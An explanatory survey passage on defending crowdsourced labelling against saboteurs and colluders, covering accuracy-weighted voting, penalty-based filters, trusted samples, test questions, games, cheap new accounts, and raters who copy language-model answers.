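When votes are weighted by accuracy, someone who lies about one question in ten and answers the rest correctly has an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 2.2, compared with 1.4 for an honest person who is right 80% of the time. Three such saboteurs have a combined weight of 6.6 and can outvote four honest people, whose combined weight is 5.5. The four would have won a plain majority vote.

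Saboteurs did still more damage when they knew which method the system used and what everyone else had answered. When they aimed to spoil as many answers as possible, a much smaller share of them than before was enough to defeat all eight methods. Collecting more answers per question generally made the methods harder to defeat, but having each person answer more questions made no significant difference.

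Simulations in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) gave similar results. Even very inaccurate estimates of workers' reputations were extremely useful for deciding who should do which task. An advanced method that worked out all the answers jointly usually improved the results, but it could do extremely badly against adversaries.

### When colluders outnumber honest people on each question

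Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for contributors whose answers are unusual. They assume only that most contributors are honest, and drop the assumption that dishonest ones follow any fixed pattern.

Their simpler method gives each contributor a penalty on every disputed question, equal to one divided by the number of people who gave the same answer. If seven people say "yes" and two say "no", each person who said "yes" gets a penalty of 1/7 and each person who said "no" gets 1/2. The method then averages each person's penalties. This works against people who mark everything "yes", as long as honest people are a large enough majority and "yes" isn't the right answer too often.

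A filter that removes the contributors with the highest average penalties fails against a small group that colludes on every question. Suppose 100 honest people answer 1,000 questions, and each question gets three of their answers, all correct. Five colluders, who make up less than 5% of contributors, then give the same wrong answer to each question and outnumber the honest people on it five to three. If the penalty for an answer is one divided by the number of people who gave it, each honest person has an average penalty of 1/3 and each colluder only 1/5, so the filter would remove honest people first.

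The second method penalises only one person on each side of a disputed question, and spreads these penalties as evenly as possible. It adds up each person's penalties instead of averaging them. In the same example, the wrong side receives 1,000 penalties, or 200 for each colluder. The right side also receives 1,000, but spread among 100 people, or about ten each. However, an honest enthusiast who answers far more questions than anyone else may also collect a high total.

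Jagabathula and colleagues proved that this method limits the damage even when the colluders know every honest answer. But they also proved that no method can prevent the damage entirely using only the answers, without considering who gave them. A group of colluders can imitate an equally large group of honest people so well that the system can do no better than guess on some questions.

On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of combining answers. This is good evidence that the penalties identify harmful contributors, but the researchers had not planted any saboteurs, and the workers removed may just have been careless.

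Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, showed that a system can still estimate everyone's error rate when almost half the workers collude in any way they like, provided the other workers make independent errors and are each equally reliable on every question. If more than half collude, the system needs some information from outside the crowd.

### A few judgements the operator can trust

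Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that an operator can do well at picking out the best items in a large collection even when most of the many people rating them are dishonest. The operator also rates a small random sample of the items.

Suppose only 20% of the raters are reliable. They roughly agree about which items are better, so they form a group. Saboteurs can form groups too, but there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The operator chooses the group whose opinions best match the trusted ratings.

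Without the trusted ratings, the reliable group could be impossible to identify. The saboteurs could copy the honest raters' behaviour but shuffle which item received which rating. Their group would then be as large and as consistent as the honest one.

The actual algorithm is less direct, because two people who each rate a few items out of thousands will almost never have rated the same item. It estimates every rater's list of top items at once, while restricting how many different patterns the lists can follow. It also limits every list to the same length, so that a saboteur who gives half the items top marks doesn't have more influence than an honest person who gives them to only a tenth.

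Let α be the share of raters who are reliable, β the share of items the operator wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss of quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the operator must rate about

1 / (βε²)

items, and each contributor about

1 / (βα³ε⁴)

if there are as many raters as items. Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, so the operator need not rate more items for a million people than for a thousand. Precision is expensive, though. Halving ε means four times as many ratings for the operator and 16 times as many for each contributor.

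The proof requires the system to assign items at random, so it doesn't cover a website where people choose what to rate. It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the operator about which items are better, though some may be harsher than others. The operator must rate items after everyone else, so that saboteurs can't adapt to the operator's ratings.

The guarantee also covers only average quality. If the system selects 1,000 items and ε is 0.05, up to 50 of them could be worthless items in place of perfect ones. That may be acceptable in a collection of picture labels, but the guarantee offers little protection against someone who wants to plant a single false fact.

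### What test questions miss

Test questions also introduce trusted answers. Yu and Yan planned to use them in their cat-and-dog labelling game. They thought test questions could be the ultimate protection against cheating, but worried that every test image takes the place of one that needs a label.

Test questions are much better at stopping players who only want points than those who want to pollute the data. Someone who answers yes/no questions at random has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten test questions right. A well-informed saboteur who lies about 2% of items, without knowing which are tests, has an 82% chance of passing all ten. The operator would need about 150 test questions to have a 95% chance of catching even one lie, and could easily mistake it for an honest error.

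Contributors may also learn which questions are tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that contributors who pool what they see can identify likely tests, because an operator has only a limited supply. Presenting the tests in random order or generating them by program did not prevent this.

In their experiments, workers who received such warnings spent longer on the suspected tests but didn't neglect the other questions, so the overall quality of their work rose. That is reassuring about people who want to be paid, but a saboteur could use the same information to answer the tests correctly and give false answers to the rest.

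Operators can keep contributors from recognising test questions by waiting until people have answered before choosing which items to check, as Steinhardt and colleagues require. But operators then find the bad contributors only after they have done the work, which is too late for a system that learns online.

### Turning a paid task into a game

Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *Quality through Flow and Immersion*, tried to attract people with less reason to cheat. The task was to judge whether web pages were relevant to search topics. In the ordinary version, workers earned two cents for each page they judged. In the game, a word from the page slid down the screen, and the player steered it towards one of three topics or "other". Players scored points for agreeing with others, and the words moved faster in each round.

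Workers earned two cents for the first round of ten words and could play four more rounds without pay. Most did, and many came back later to improve their scores. In all, 795 people made 105,221 judgements, and about 84% of the judgements were unpaid.

Eickhoff and colleagues classed 13.5% of the judgements in the ordinary task as cheating, compared with 2.3% in the game. They counted someone as a cheat if at least 67% of that person's judgements disagreed with the majority. In the game, they also counted attempts to claim payment with a forged completion code.

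The difference is large, but this definition detects only people who cheat on their own. If a group agreed on wrong answers and became the majority, the honest players would count as cheats. The game also rewarded agreement, which may have lowered the measured rate by encouraging players to guess what others would say.

Players cheated less in the game, but their individual judgements were less accurate, matching expert labels 65% of the time compared with 73% for the ordinary task. Accuracy fell from 72% in the first round to 54% in the fifth, as players had less time to think. Each pairing of a page with a topic received 32 judgements on average, and combining them raised accuracy to 82%.

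Part of the improvement in honesty may have come from attracting different people. In a survey, workers who preferred the game were younger and typically earned more than those who preferred the ordinary task, so two cents probably mattered less to them. This supports using games to avoid cheating for money, but pranksters and organised saboteurs don't need to be paid, and a game may appeal to them too.

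### Cheap new accounts

A contributor's bad reputation is useful only while they keep the same account. Karger and colleagues point out that nobody can stop a worker from opening a new one, and that many methods of tracking workers fail for this reason. The liar's answers in the worked example were informative because the system had many of them on record. With a new account, the liar would again count as an ordinary voter.

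Short records also weaken the statistics. In simulations, Karger and colleagues found that their method did no better than a majority vote unless

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

where ℓ is the number of answers per question and r the number of questions per contributor. If q is 0.1 and each account answers 51 questions, four answers per question are enough to pass this threshold. If each account answers only six questions, it takes 22.

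One person opening many accounts is a greater threat, because all these guarantees concern shares of accounts, not of people. A system with 1,000 honest accounts loses its honest majority if one person controls 1,000 more. Jagabathula and colleagues note that paid platforms have some protection, since a cheat may have to forge a bank account or credit card for each identity. Most games and chatbots lack this protection because they don't pay their users.

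An operator can slow sabotage by ignoring a new account's answers until it has given, say, 20 good ones. A saboteur with 1,000 accounts would then need to give 20,000 good answers before any bad ones counted, which would take about 28 hours at five seconds each. Honest newcomers would also have to wait for their answers to count, and the delay would do little to stop someone who could automate the answers.

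A trusted sample still works when most accounts are fake, but honest contributors have to do much more work. If fake accounts reduce the reliable share of contributors from 50% to 10%, each contributor must supply 125 times as many ratings under the formula of Steinhardt and colleagues, while the operator's own workload hardly changes.

### Raters who use language models

Automated answers were a concern before today's language models. Pei, Mayer and colleagues (2020) report that psychologists noticed a sudden rise in poor survey responses on Mechanical Turk in August 2018, which set off a scare about bots. A contributor who uses a current language model to answer questions would be harder to detect, because most of the answers would be good.

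The main danger is that many people may use the same model and so make the same mistakes without coordinating. Suppose three of five contributors use a model that is right 90% of the time. Their shared answer always wins the majority vote, so the result is right 90% of the time. If all five instead answered independently and were each right 80% of the time, the majority vote would be right 94% of the time.

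Reliability ratings would make this worse. The three always agree with the accepted answer, so Dawid and Skene's method would rate them as almost perfect and give the other two less influence. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, would probably also favour people who copied a model's consistent answers. Test questions would catch few of them, since the model would answer most of the questions correctly.

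For factual questions, the operator could use a trusted sample to measure how often the shared answers are wrong. Ratings of a chatbot's replies are a harder case, because the operator wants to know what people prefer but would be collecting another model's preferences instead. Even with a trusted sample, the operator would miss the problem if the trusted raters had consulted the same model.
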